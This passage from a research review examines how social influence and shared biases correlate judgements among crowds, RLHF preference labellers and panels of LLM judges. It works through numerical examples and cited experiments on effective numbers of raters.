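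In the same example, the five people's average squared error falls from 48.2 to 27. Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that individual estimates had also improved in the Zurich data. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed and explained that, by the diversity prediction theorem, average individual error must fall when the spread falls and the group's error stays the same. The reply warned of "collective tunnel vision" in groups whose members have all improved.

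Both sides seem right, about different users of the estimates. Someone who will act on their own estimate gains by seeing other people's, but an outsider who collects all the estimates gains little and may be misled by how closely they agree. Similarly, the students were rating their confidence in their own estimates, which had become more accurate, so some of the increase seems justified. The only mistake would be to treat twelve confident and similar answers as twelve separate pieces of evidence.

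The effective number of raters can also mislead here, because it can fall when the group's average is no less precise. Suppose twelve raters make independent errors with a variance of 1, and then each moves halfway to the group's average. Their average does not change, so it is as precise as before. But the error correlation rises from 0 to 0.2, and the effective number falls from 12 to 3.75. It falls only because each rater is now more accurate, with an error variance of 0.31. A higher correlation after people exchange answers therefore doesn't prove that the average got worse. A developer who wants both the better individual answers and the original spread can record everyone's answer before showing them anyone else's.

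### Networks with and without a centre

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that exchanging answers can make a group's average answer more accurate. According to Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017), more than 1,300 people took part in networks of 40, with three tries at each task. Becker and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three arrangements. In decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of contacts. In centralised networks, some people had much more influence than others. A control group used the same interface but saw nobody else's answers.

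The average estimate became more accurate in the decentralised networks, even as individual estimates grew more alike. In the centralised networks, the average moved towards the estimates of the most influential people and was as likely to become less accurate as more accurate.

If everyone has the same number of contacts and moves the same fraction of the way towards their contacts' average, the group's average does not change. The improvement occurred because people with more accurate estimates moved less. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 100, 140 and 150, which average 130. If each moves halfway to the average of the other two, the new average is still 130. If the accurate person stays at 100 and the other two move halfway, to 132.5 and 135, the average falls to 122.5.

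This requires accurate people to revise their answers less than inaccurate people do, which will not be true for every kind of question. A follow-up experiment on financial forecasts did not repeat the gain. Individuals still became more accurate, but the groups converged on the average of their first estimates without improving it.

In the centralised networks, as in Boland's model of voters who copy an opinion leader, the group depends too heavily on one person's error. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) applies the same idea to whether groups do better by talking or by exchanging numbers. It argues that studies had conflicting results because researchers looked for one general effect of communication. Talkative or persuasive people can dominate a discussion, which makes it more centralised than an exchange of numbers, and a centralised group improves only if those people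 pull the average towards the truth. Such models treat influence as a weighted average of numbers and leave out other things people may share, such as evidence that makes a hard question easy. Dietrich and Spiekermann hoped deliberation would have this benefit.

Later work has looked for the same benefit outside trivia questions. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* cites studies in which decentralised networks reduced political polarisation, misjudgements of the risks of smoking, and racial and gender bias in clinical settings. *Experimental Evidence That Social Learning in Structured Information-Sharing Networks Corrects Anchoring Bias* (Isch and Centola, 2026) reports that exchanging information reduced the pull of an arbitrary starting number, while people who worked alone did not correct themselves. If everyone sees the same starting number, its pull biases the group's answers.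 *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making* (Burton, 2024) describes algorithms that change who sees whose answers as a task proceeds, and tests them in simulations and an online experiment.

### The shape of the first estimates

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They re-analysed four published experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups, who had worked on 54 estimation tasks. In their model, the group's final estimate is

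*ω × influential person's first estimate + (1 − ω) × average first estimate*

where ω is 0 if everyone has equal influence and 1 if one person decides everything. Any member is equally likely to be the influential one.

A group with an influential member can be more accurate than the plain average when a few first estimates are wildly wrong. Suppose the truth is 150, nine people say 100, and one says 2,000. The plain average is 290, an error of 140. If ω is ⅓ and the influential person is one of the nine, the result is 227, an error of 77. If the influential person is the tenth, the result is 860. The centralised group is closer to the truth in nine of the ten cases.

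The data fitted this prediction. For each task, Almaatouq and colleagues checked whether the first estimates looked more like a bell curve or a log-normal curve, which has a long upper tail. Decentralised groups had smaller errors than centralised groups when the bell curve fitted better, and larger errors when the log-normal curve did. The log-normal curve fitted better for most tasks.

The example also shows a weakness of the argument, which is based only on how often the centralised group is closer to the truth, and not on how far off it is the rest of the time. The average absolute error is 140 for both kinds of group, but the average squared error is nearly three times as large for the centralised group. If the influential person is chosen at random, giving that person extra weight can never reduce the expected squared error, because it adds noise without changing the expected result.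 Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of structures can depend on how one measures error. If the problem is a few wild estimates, taking the median is a simpler solution that doesn't require anyone to influence the others. In this example the median is 100, an error of 50.

They suggest that an organisation could use past data to choose a structure, because similar tasks tend to produce similar distributions of first estimates. Helpfulness scores from 0 to 4 cannot have a long tail, so this particular argument for influential members would hardly apply. But the re-analysis covers only estimates of positive quantities with a known true value, not rating scales.

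### Answering one after another

In Lorenz's and Becker's experiments, everyone gave an independent answer before seeing any others. Many online ratings come in sequence instead, and later raters may see the earlier ones before forming a view. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), Frey and van de Rijt had people answer two-option questions in turn. Only some could see how often earlier participants had chosen each option.

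Their laboratory experiment had eight sessions. On the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, majorities were correct in 179 of 200 cases when people answered independently and in 160 of 200 when they saw the earlier answers. Answering independently produced more correct majorities in seven sessions and the same number in the eighth. Individual votes, however, were more accurate when people saw the earlier answers.

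A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose eleven people answer in turn, and each would be right 70% of the time alone. Each follows their own judgement unless one option is ahead by two votes, in which case they choose it. Votes are then right 80% of the time on average, because most people join a lead that is usually correct. But the majority is right only 84% of the time, compared with 92% if all eleven had answered independently. Once an option is two votes ahead, the remaining votes add no information, so two early mistakes can decide the result.

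The participants did not follow such a strict rule, but earlier answers strongly influenced them. In the laboratory, a typical participant's odds of choosing correctly were about 35 times as high when all earlier answers were correct as when all were wrong.

Frey and van de Rijt also tested groups of 100 online. Long sequences eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities sustained themselves on hard ones. Their mathematical model has a similar threshold between easy and hard questions. At one strength of influence they consider, a question that 30% of people get wrong alone has a single stable outcome, with nearly everyone right. A question that 40% get wrong alone has two stable outcomes, and whether nearly everyone is right or only 19% are depends on early luck.

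The result reverses for questions that most people get wrong alone. Independent groups of 100 reached a correct majority on 9% of these questions, compared with 30% for groups whose members saw earlier answers. A large independent group is almost certain to be wrong on such questions, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, so dependence can hardly make it worse, but a few early correct votes can start a run of correct ones. Online groups of 15 showed no such benefit, and the experiment included few of these questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

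### A thousand questions

Most of these experiments used few questions, and the choice of questions can determine the result. For *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (2019), Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions on 50 topics, including product prices and dog breeds. They took the crowd's answer to be the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice questions.

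When people answered independently, the crowd ranked on average at the 66th percentile of individuals on numerical questions and the 60th on multiple-choice ones. The multiple-choice figure understates the crowd's accuracy because ties are common. If 80 of 100 people choose the right option and the crowd does too, it ties with all 80 and ranks at only about the 60th percentile.

When ranked over a whole topic of twenty questions rather than on single questions, the crowd rose to the 86th percentile for numerical topics and the 87th for multiple choice. Individuals who did well on one question often did badly on the next, while the crowd did consistently well. The gain was smaller where some participants consistently knew more than the crowd. It was 13 percentile points for countries' populations, compared with 32 for retail prices. The crowd is therefore only modestly better than a typical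 member for a single answer, but much better for a long series of answers.

Simoiu and colleagues also assigned people at random to see different information before answering:

| What people saw | Crowd's percentile, numerical | Average relative error, numerical | Correct, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 0.22 | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 69 | 0.17 | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 67 | 0.16 | 71% |
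| Consensus so far | 63 | 0.19 | 67% |

The percentiles compare each crowd with the people who saw nothing. Seeing recent or confident answers did not significantly change the crowd's rank. Seeing the consensus lowered it, and on multiple-choice questions the crowd gave about 30 fewer correct answers out of 600. On numerical questions, the consensus lowered the crowd's rank but also reduced its average relative error, so whether it helped depends on the measure. This may be because the consensus prevented a few very large errors, which dominate the average, while making many ordinary answers slightly worse.

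The problems with showing people the consensus came from bad starts. The first three people to answer each question saw no one else's answers, so a good or bad start was a matter of luck. After a bad start, crowds that saw the consensus did not recover, while those that saw recent or confident answers did. An early mistake soon drops out of the three latest answers but can stay in a running consensus for a long time.

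### Paying for individual or group accuracy

The reward can also affect how much people copy. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) asked 141 people in 23 groups to place locations on a map of London. Participants answered twice, and on some questions they saw the group's average position in between. They earned entries in a prize draw based on either their own accuracy or their group's.

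People who saw the average moved towards it when their own accuracy counted, and the group's final answer became less accurate. When the group's accuracy counted, seeing the average affected neither the spread nor the accuracy. This fits the dispute over the Zurich data, because copying can be a sensible way to improve one's own answer even if it doesn't improve the group's.

If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the group's average, the average doesn't change. The group could therefore have lost accuracy only if people moved by different fractions, or if those who saw the average lost improvements they would otherwise have made on their second try. The groups were also small, with four to eight members, so the result is better evidence that pay affects copying than that copying generally harms a group.

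### Ratings that have no known answer

The experiments so far used questions with known answers, so the experimenters could tell whether influence helped. Online ratings and preference labels often have no such answer. Simoiu and colleagues describe a large randomised experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) on a website similar to Reddit, where users vote on each other's contributions. Showing people earlier ratings biased their own and led to herding that affected the collective result. Randomisation is essential for this conclusion, since a contribution with good early ratings might otherwise receive good later ones simply because it is good.

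A music experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), which Simoiu and colleagues also describe, comes closer to a conflict of tastes. More than 14,000 people could download up to 48 unfamiliar songs, and some of them saw what earlier participants had downloaded. Stronger influence from earlier participants made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Two groups of the same size could therefore rank the same songs quite differently. If a developer trained a reward model on votes that people cast after seeing a running total, some of the model's scores would also depend on who happened to vote first.

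Developers can avoid that problem by hiding earlier votes, and paid labellers often work alone anyway. But working alone removes only the correlation that comes from seeing other people's answers. Labellers may also share mistakes for other reasons, and none of these experiments measures how many.

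## Measurements of the people who label AI training data

Labellers who never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes, because they follow the same guidelines, prefer the same features in a response and often work for the same company. How much harm this does depends on whether judgements are averaged across raters or across items, and RLHF usually averages across items.

### Where the averaging happens

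Many preference datasets have only one label for each pair of responses, so labels can't be averaged within a pair. The averaging happens when the developer fits a reward model to all the labels together. If one rater accidentally picks the worse of two travel tips and others choose sensibly on similar pairs, the sensible labels outweigh the mistake because the model fits them all with the same parameters.

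Accidental mistakes still distort the fitted scores. Suppose raters would choose the better response 90% of the time, but a faulty button reverses 20% of their labels at random. The better response then wins only 74% of comparisons (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%), and the fitted gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0, although with enough labels the better response still gets the higher score.

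A shared leaning does not cancel in this way. Suppose every rater adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing a response for each extra 100 words. (In the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds, or logarithm of the odds, equal the difference between the two scores.)

*log-odds of choosing A = quality of A − quality of B + 0.5 × extra length of A, in hundreds of words*

If A and B are equally good and A is 100 words longer, raters choose A 62% of the time. A developer who estimates the length bonus from such pairs can expect a result in these ranges:

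| Labels | 95% range for the estimated bonus |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.496 to 0.504 |

Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the bonus raters give to longer answers, but doesn't remove it. An answer with 300 words of padding gains 1.5 points, so it outscores a concise answer that is one point better. Training against the reward model can then amplify this bias toward length.

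Comparisons identify only differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues explain, so a leaning that favours both responses equally cancels out. For the same reason, labels carry no information about a feature on which the two responses never differ. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the labels don't determine how the reward model scores a rude response. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that language models tend to give similar responses by default, which limits what a developer can learn about people's preferences. Its dataset, Community Alignment, therefore uses a sampling method that makes the candidate responses differ more.

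### Three raters per pair or three times as many pairs

A developer who can pay for 30,000 labels could collect three on each of 10,000 pairs of responses or one on each of 30,000. People who label the same pair see the same misleading features, so their errors can be correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, three labels are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and the 10,000 pairs provide about as much information as 18,750 pairs with one label each. For fitting a reward model, labeling more pairs is usually better unless new pairs are expensive to produce, but neither plan changes how much labelers favor longer responses.

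Taking a majority vote on each pair before training loses still more information. If three raters are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority is right 78% of the time. But 10,000 majority labels carry about a third less information about a weak preference than 30,000 individual labels.

If each pair of responses has only one label, nobody can distinguish a careless rater from a hard pair or measure how raters' errors correlate. A developer can solve this by collecting many labels for each pair in a small sample. In the Community Alignment dataset, at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts.

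### What agreement figures measure

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters choose the same response. *TaP* (2025) describes a method for generating preference data automatically. It reports that human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 samples, above its comparison range of 60% to 75%.

Suppose two raters agree on 80% of pairs of responses. If they are equally accurate and err independently, each is right about 89% of the time. But if both ignore quality and pick the longer response 89% of the time, they still agree on 80% of pairs. If the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, each rater is then right only 58% of the time.

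Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report much higher agreement for a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.890. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and it penalises large differences more heavily than small ones.

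Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to how they screened annotators and partly to how they processed the labels. For each pair, they kept the three labels closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points. If five people answer −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, this method keeps 1, 2 and 2 and records a clear win for the second response, although one person thought the first was much better. At least three of any five labels favour the same response and therefore lie within 2 points of each other, so a pair with five labels is never dropped for disagreement.

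This selection greatly raises kappa. If five raters chose among the six options at random, the three closest labels would still give a weighted kappa of about 0.89. With three random raters, the rule would discard 72% of pairs, and the remaining pairs would give a kappa of about 0.83. Reward models trained on the dataset's labels scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, so the labels are clearly not random, but the kappa alone is not enough to establish that.

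The history of these datasets partly explains the interest in filtering. Wang and colleagues describe early general-purpose collections, such as HH-RLHF and Open Assistant, as low-quality because they relied on weak models, or on crowdworkers and volunteers with limited checks. Later projects trained annotators, tested them and removed outliers. These steps reduce careless errors, but removing outliers may also exclude a rater who looked up a fact that everyone else got wrong.

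### Disagreement that is not noise

Low agreement can come from consistent differences in preference rather than carelessness. If half of all raters always prefer blunt answers and half always prefer gentle ones, two randomly chosen raters agree 50% of the time, the same rate as if everyone tossed a coin.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, looked for patterns in such disagreement. They had 100 people from the recruitment platform Prolific each rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline. People who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while participants who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones.

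These effects are real but small. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while participants' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues also included combinations of traits. They point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Even so, most disagreement between individuals remains unexplained, and it could come from unmeasured values, ordinary noise or both.

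A more direct way to separate the two is to ask the same person again, because people with settled tastes will repeat their answers and people who are guessing often won't.

### Asking the same person again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they form some opinions on the spot from whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

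One study used PRISM and PluriHarms to find cases where one person rated two very similar items. It counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The cut-off is close to one standard deviation of the differences. If differences follow a bell curve, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation, so the 36% in PluriHarms is unsurprising.

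Some people gave very different scores to the same or similar items. One person in PRISM saw the greeting "Hello" with the same friendly reply three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. One person in PluriHarms scored two requests for help with disabling a reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues regarded as equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, though the equivalence was one researcher's judgement.

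For their best-known result, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each annotator's ratings within each theme. They then divided it by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random. A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator rates prompts within a theme similarly.

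This ratio probably doesn't measure consistency. Suppose the correct scores for five privacy prompts, ranging from harmless to dangerous, are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. An annotator who gives these scores has a variance of 800. Another who gives every prompt 80 has a variance of zero and looks perfectly consistent, despite missing every difference between the prompts.

Annotators with lower ratios rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is associated with lenient judgements and so is not symmetric noise. To measure the effect on majority votes, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and checked whether most rated its harm above 50. They report that filtering out annotators with high ratios flipped the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts.

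The paper's appendix gives numbers that don't match the 18.6%. Keeping only the annotators with low ratios changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only those with high ratios changed it on 11. The 18.6% would fit if it combined both counts (28 out of 150) or if the comparison covered only about 91 prompts. It seems safer to say that filtering changed the verdict on between 11% and 19% of prompts. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset, because about 64% of these prompts were near the middle of the harm scale by design, where a small shift can flip a majority.

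The experiment shows that the choice of annotators can change a good number of five-person verdicts. It doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better, because there is no reference label for how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Their practical advice is sound even if the ratio is flawed. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats reveal idiosyncratic error but not a shared leaning, because annotators who always reward length will do so the second time too, as will those who consistently take "helpful" to mean "comforting".

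### Leanings that most labellers share

Finding a leaning that raters share requires looking at which features of a response they prefer. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear model that predicts preferences from descriptions of responses. In SHP, a dataset from online forums, the largest coefficient was +0.217, for conveying surprise. Being "longer and more detailed" had a coefficient of +0.170, and providing minimal detail had one of −0.172. In HH-RLHF, the coefficients were +0.283 for educational content and +0.206 for clear, distinct sections.

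These coefficients describe raters' choices but don't isolate their errors, because detail often makes an answer better. If an extra 100 words improves answers by 0.3 on average and raters' bias toward length adds another 0.5, a model fitted only to length and labels will give an estimate of 0.8. The labels alone can't be used to separate the two parts.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests whether preference models favor vague responses. Its instructions call for rewriting a response as a broad overview that mentions many aspects without detail, and then as a more concrete version of about the same length. If a model rates the vague version higher, length cannot be the reason. The same method could test whether human raters favor vagueness.

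A few features seem to account for much of what labellers reward. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text into simple components, to describe what each of seven datasets can measure and what its annotators prefer. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets. One concept was giving a multi-paragraph response with headers. If raters overvalue one of these features, the error affects every pair in which the responses differ on it.

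Raters' backgrounds and stated priorities add little to predictions of their choices. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a model with one set of feature weights for everyone scored 65.6. The score was 65.3 when the weights varied with demographics and 65.5 when they varied with stated priorities. People may reward much the same features whatever they say matters to them, or they may differ in ways that are hard to estimate from a few choices each.

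The evidence suggests that raters slightly but unevenly favor responses that agree with the user's views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found people tended to prefer responses in HH-RLHF that matched their beliefs, and that Cheng and colleagues found slightly more flattery in preferred responses across four datasets. Its own analysis covers HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so some of the apparent preference for flattery is a preference for correct answers when the user is right.

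Claims that raters favour a confident tone are easier to find than measurements of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the preference for fluent wrong answers as a common source of error and recommends fact-checking and expert labels, but that does not establish how often raters prefer such answers. Careful data collection can apparently keep bias from the order of responses small. The average preference in Wang and colleagues' dataset was −0.003 on the scale from −3 to 3, so raters as a group hardly favoured whichever response came first.

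### Tired or distressed raters

Working conditions may also cause raters' judgements to shift in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that long exposure to distressing material leads raters to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This hypothesis is untested. It is based mainly on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses.

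In their model, a fraction f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, which raises their chance of choosing a comforting response by δ. The overall chance then rises by f × δ, or 3 percentage points when f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15. On an evenly matched pair, the comforting response would therefore win 53% of comparisons, and the reward model would score it 0.12 higher.

Correlation between raters makes this shift harder to detect without changing its size. Suppose 1,000 raters each label one pair and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The typical error in an estimated share near 50% grows from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, which would easily hide a shift of 3 points.

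Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation increases with the time they have spent on distressing content.
- Models show the comforting style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models from differently treated groups of raters differ most on prompts about trauma.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to practical advice when users are distressed.
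- Affected models are more likely to engage supportively on borderline safety prompts, such as those mentioning suicidal thoughts, than to give a standard refusal.

Only the prediction about exposure time concerns the raters themselves, and testing it requires companies' private records. The other predictions concern a model's behaviour, which could have other causes, such as a company's decision to make its product warmer. The proposed pilot study would check whether the measures of style are reliable, not whether raters' distress caused the style. The idea would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, model and guidelines.

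### Instructions, recruitment and AI tools

Giving all raters the same instructions is a more ordinary source of shared error. Wang and colleagues, for example, told annotators to consider whether the code in programming answers had enough comments. That standard is reasonable, but it could lead all the annotators to overrate heavily commented code.

The company that manages the raters may also affect their judgements. Wang and colleagues used Scale AI for general, science and programming questions and Translated for other languages. Scale AI's raters mostly gave clear verdicts, while Translated's more often gave hedged ones. The companies may train raters differently, explicitly or not, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the company.

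Raters with similar backgrounds can make correlated errors because they share assumptions. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions contributed to Wang and colleagues' dataset, which should reduce this problem for general questions. But annotators needed software engineering experience for programming questions and a relevant degree for science questions. These specialists should make fewer mistakes, though they may share a preference for technical answers that beginners find hard to follow.

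Labellers who consult AI tools could make the same errors without communicating. Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to search the internet but prohibited language models, though the ban alone doesn't show how many complied. Boland's model of voters who copy an opinion leader can be used to estimate the effect. If every labeller asks the same chatbot about 30% of pairs, and it is as accurate as they are, their errors correlate at 0.09, which limits any number of labellers to the precision of about 11 independent ones. At 50%, the limit is 4. Using different chatbots may not help much, since *TaP* found that language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. The labels would also reflect the chatbot's biases, such as GPT-4's preference for its own responses, which Wang and colleagues mention.

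Some developers use AI labellers openly. According to Wang and colleagues, the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets rely on GPT-4's judgements, so each has in effect one rater, whose biases affect all its labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined human guidance with AI labelling, and the resulting labels matched the project's human-verified labels better than those from people or AI alone. Because the human-verified labels came from the same project, a bias in its guidelines could affect both sets of labels and go unnoticed.

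### The correlation nobody has measured

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk wrote in September 2026 that no one had directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators who share working conditions. The error correlation can't be determined from the figures in this section either, because agreement rates also depend on the annotators' competence, and filtering distorts them further. Estimates of effective votes exist for a language-inference dataset, but language inference is a different task from choosing between AI responses.

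Agreement alone leaves a very wide range of possibilities. If two equally competent raters agree on 80% of pairs, the correlation between their errors depends on how often each is right:

| Competence | Error correlation | Ten raters count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 0.22 | 3.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.6 |

The last row describes the pair of raters who picked the longer response. To find the right row for a real pool, a developer needs several labels for each pair of responses and reference labels from outside the pool. Community Alignment and PluriHarms have many raters per item, so they could be used to measure how strongly people's ratings correlate. But ratings of harm or helpfulness often have no correct answer, so a high correlation could mean either shared mistakes or shared values. The measurement would be fairly simple for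 questions of fact, where experts can check the answers.

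## Tests of judge panels and of methods that correct for shared error

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters. Some combine several models into a panel of judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Error correlation is easier to measure between models than between people, because a researcher can give every model the same items and check the answers against reference labels.

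### Nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of the three datasets in ChaosNLI, a collection of language questions with 100 human answers each, and treated the most common human answer as the reference label. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, a judge picks the more plausible account of what happened between two events. Another 1,000 items came from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two AI responses.

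Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges correlated, then used the average correlation in the formula for the effective number of raters.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority correct | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge correct | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
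| Predicted majority if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On the three language datasets, the nine judges count as 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. On MNLI, five judges already count as 1.96, so the other four add only about 0.2. The best single judge ties with the panel on MNLI, where the 0.2-point difference is well within chance, and beats it on the other three datasets.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those unanimous answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimity is still informative, since the panel was wrong on 37% of the items where at least one judge dissented. But a developer who accepts every unanimous verdict without checking would let through far more mistakes than they would with nine independent judges.

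Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the options or adding some randomness to the answers made little difference, leaving the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18, but asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Mixing companies helped only slightly, since errors correlated at about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it a little.

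### What the independent panel stands for

To predict how an independent panel would do, Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them. For each judge and level, Kohli then calculated how often the judge gave each possible answer, depending on which answer was correct. A simulation used these rates to draw each judge's vote independently, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times per item. The simulated panel scored 94% on MNLI, 22 points above the real panel.

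Three levels control for difficulty only coarsely. Suppose that, within one level, every judge has a 95% chance of being right on half of the items and a 45% chance on the other half, and that the judges vote independently on any given item. The simulation would give every judge a 70% chance on every item and predict that a majority of nine would be right 90% of the time, but the true figure would be 69%. The error correlation would be 0.30 and the effective number of judges 2.7. These are close to Kohli's figures, although the errors in this example are correlated only because the same items are hard for every judge.

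Kohli found that difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained 6.8% of the gap on MNLI when items were split into three levels and 13.5% when they were split into ten. It left at least 66% of the gap unexplained on every language dataset. But people may agree on an item that misleads models, so even fine levels of human disagreement would miss part of what makes an item hard for a model. The gap is therefore good evidence that models share errors, but it doesn't show clearly why they do. Shared errors do the same harm to a developer who relies on the majority, whatever causes them.

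The reference label is also open to question, because it is a poll result. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. For 22 of these, fewer than half of the 100 people polled had chosen the reference label, and across all 51, about 35% of people had given the panel's answer. Some of these "errors" may be sensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity cannot explain all of the correlation. The effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was lowest of all on RewardBench, whose reference labels do not come from such a poll.

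The comparison with the best judge favours that judge, because Kohli identified it from the same reference labels that measured its accuracy. The best judge also varied between datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, 3.7 points less than the panel. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, so a panel is a sensible choice for a developer who does not know which judge is best. With a few hundred reference labels from the same task, a developer could usually detect a lead as large as the 6.5 points on SNLI.

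Kohli also reports that panels of people have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool of 100 instead of following the same people across items. This removes any correlation between two people who consistently read sentences in the same way. The reference label is the majority label in that pool, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct. Both choices may make people look more independent than they are, so the comparison cannot establish that human panels are twice as good.

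### Newer and larger panels

Kohli's models are no longer the strongest available, but newer ones gave much the same result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, judge items from the same three datasets. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges were equivalent to 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent judges on the three datasets.

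They also measured how closely the judges' votes matched the full range of human answers. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a good panel should split in roughly the same way. By this measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 randomly drawn human labels on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would add only about 0.1 or less. Another measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from the human answers were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. However, Li and colleagues constructed a panel whose errors became more varied while its vote shares moved further from the human ones, so variety alone is not enough. An effective number therefore needs a stated purpose, since a panel worth two votes for finding the most common answer may be worth three or four for estimating how people divide.

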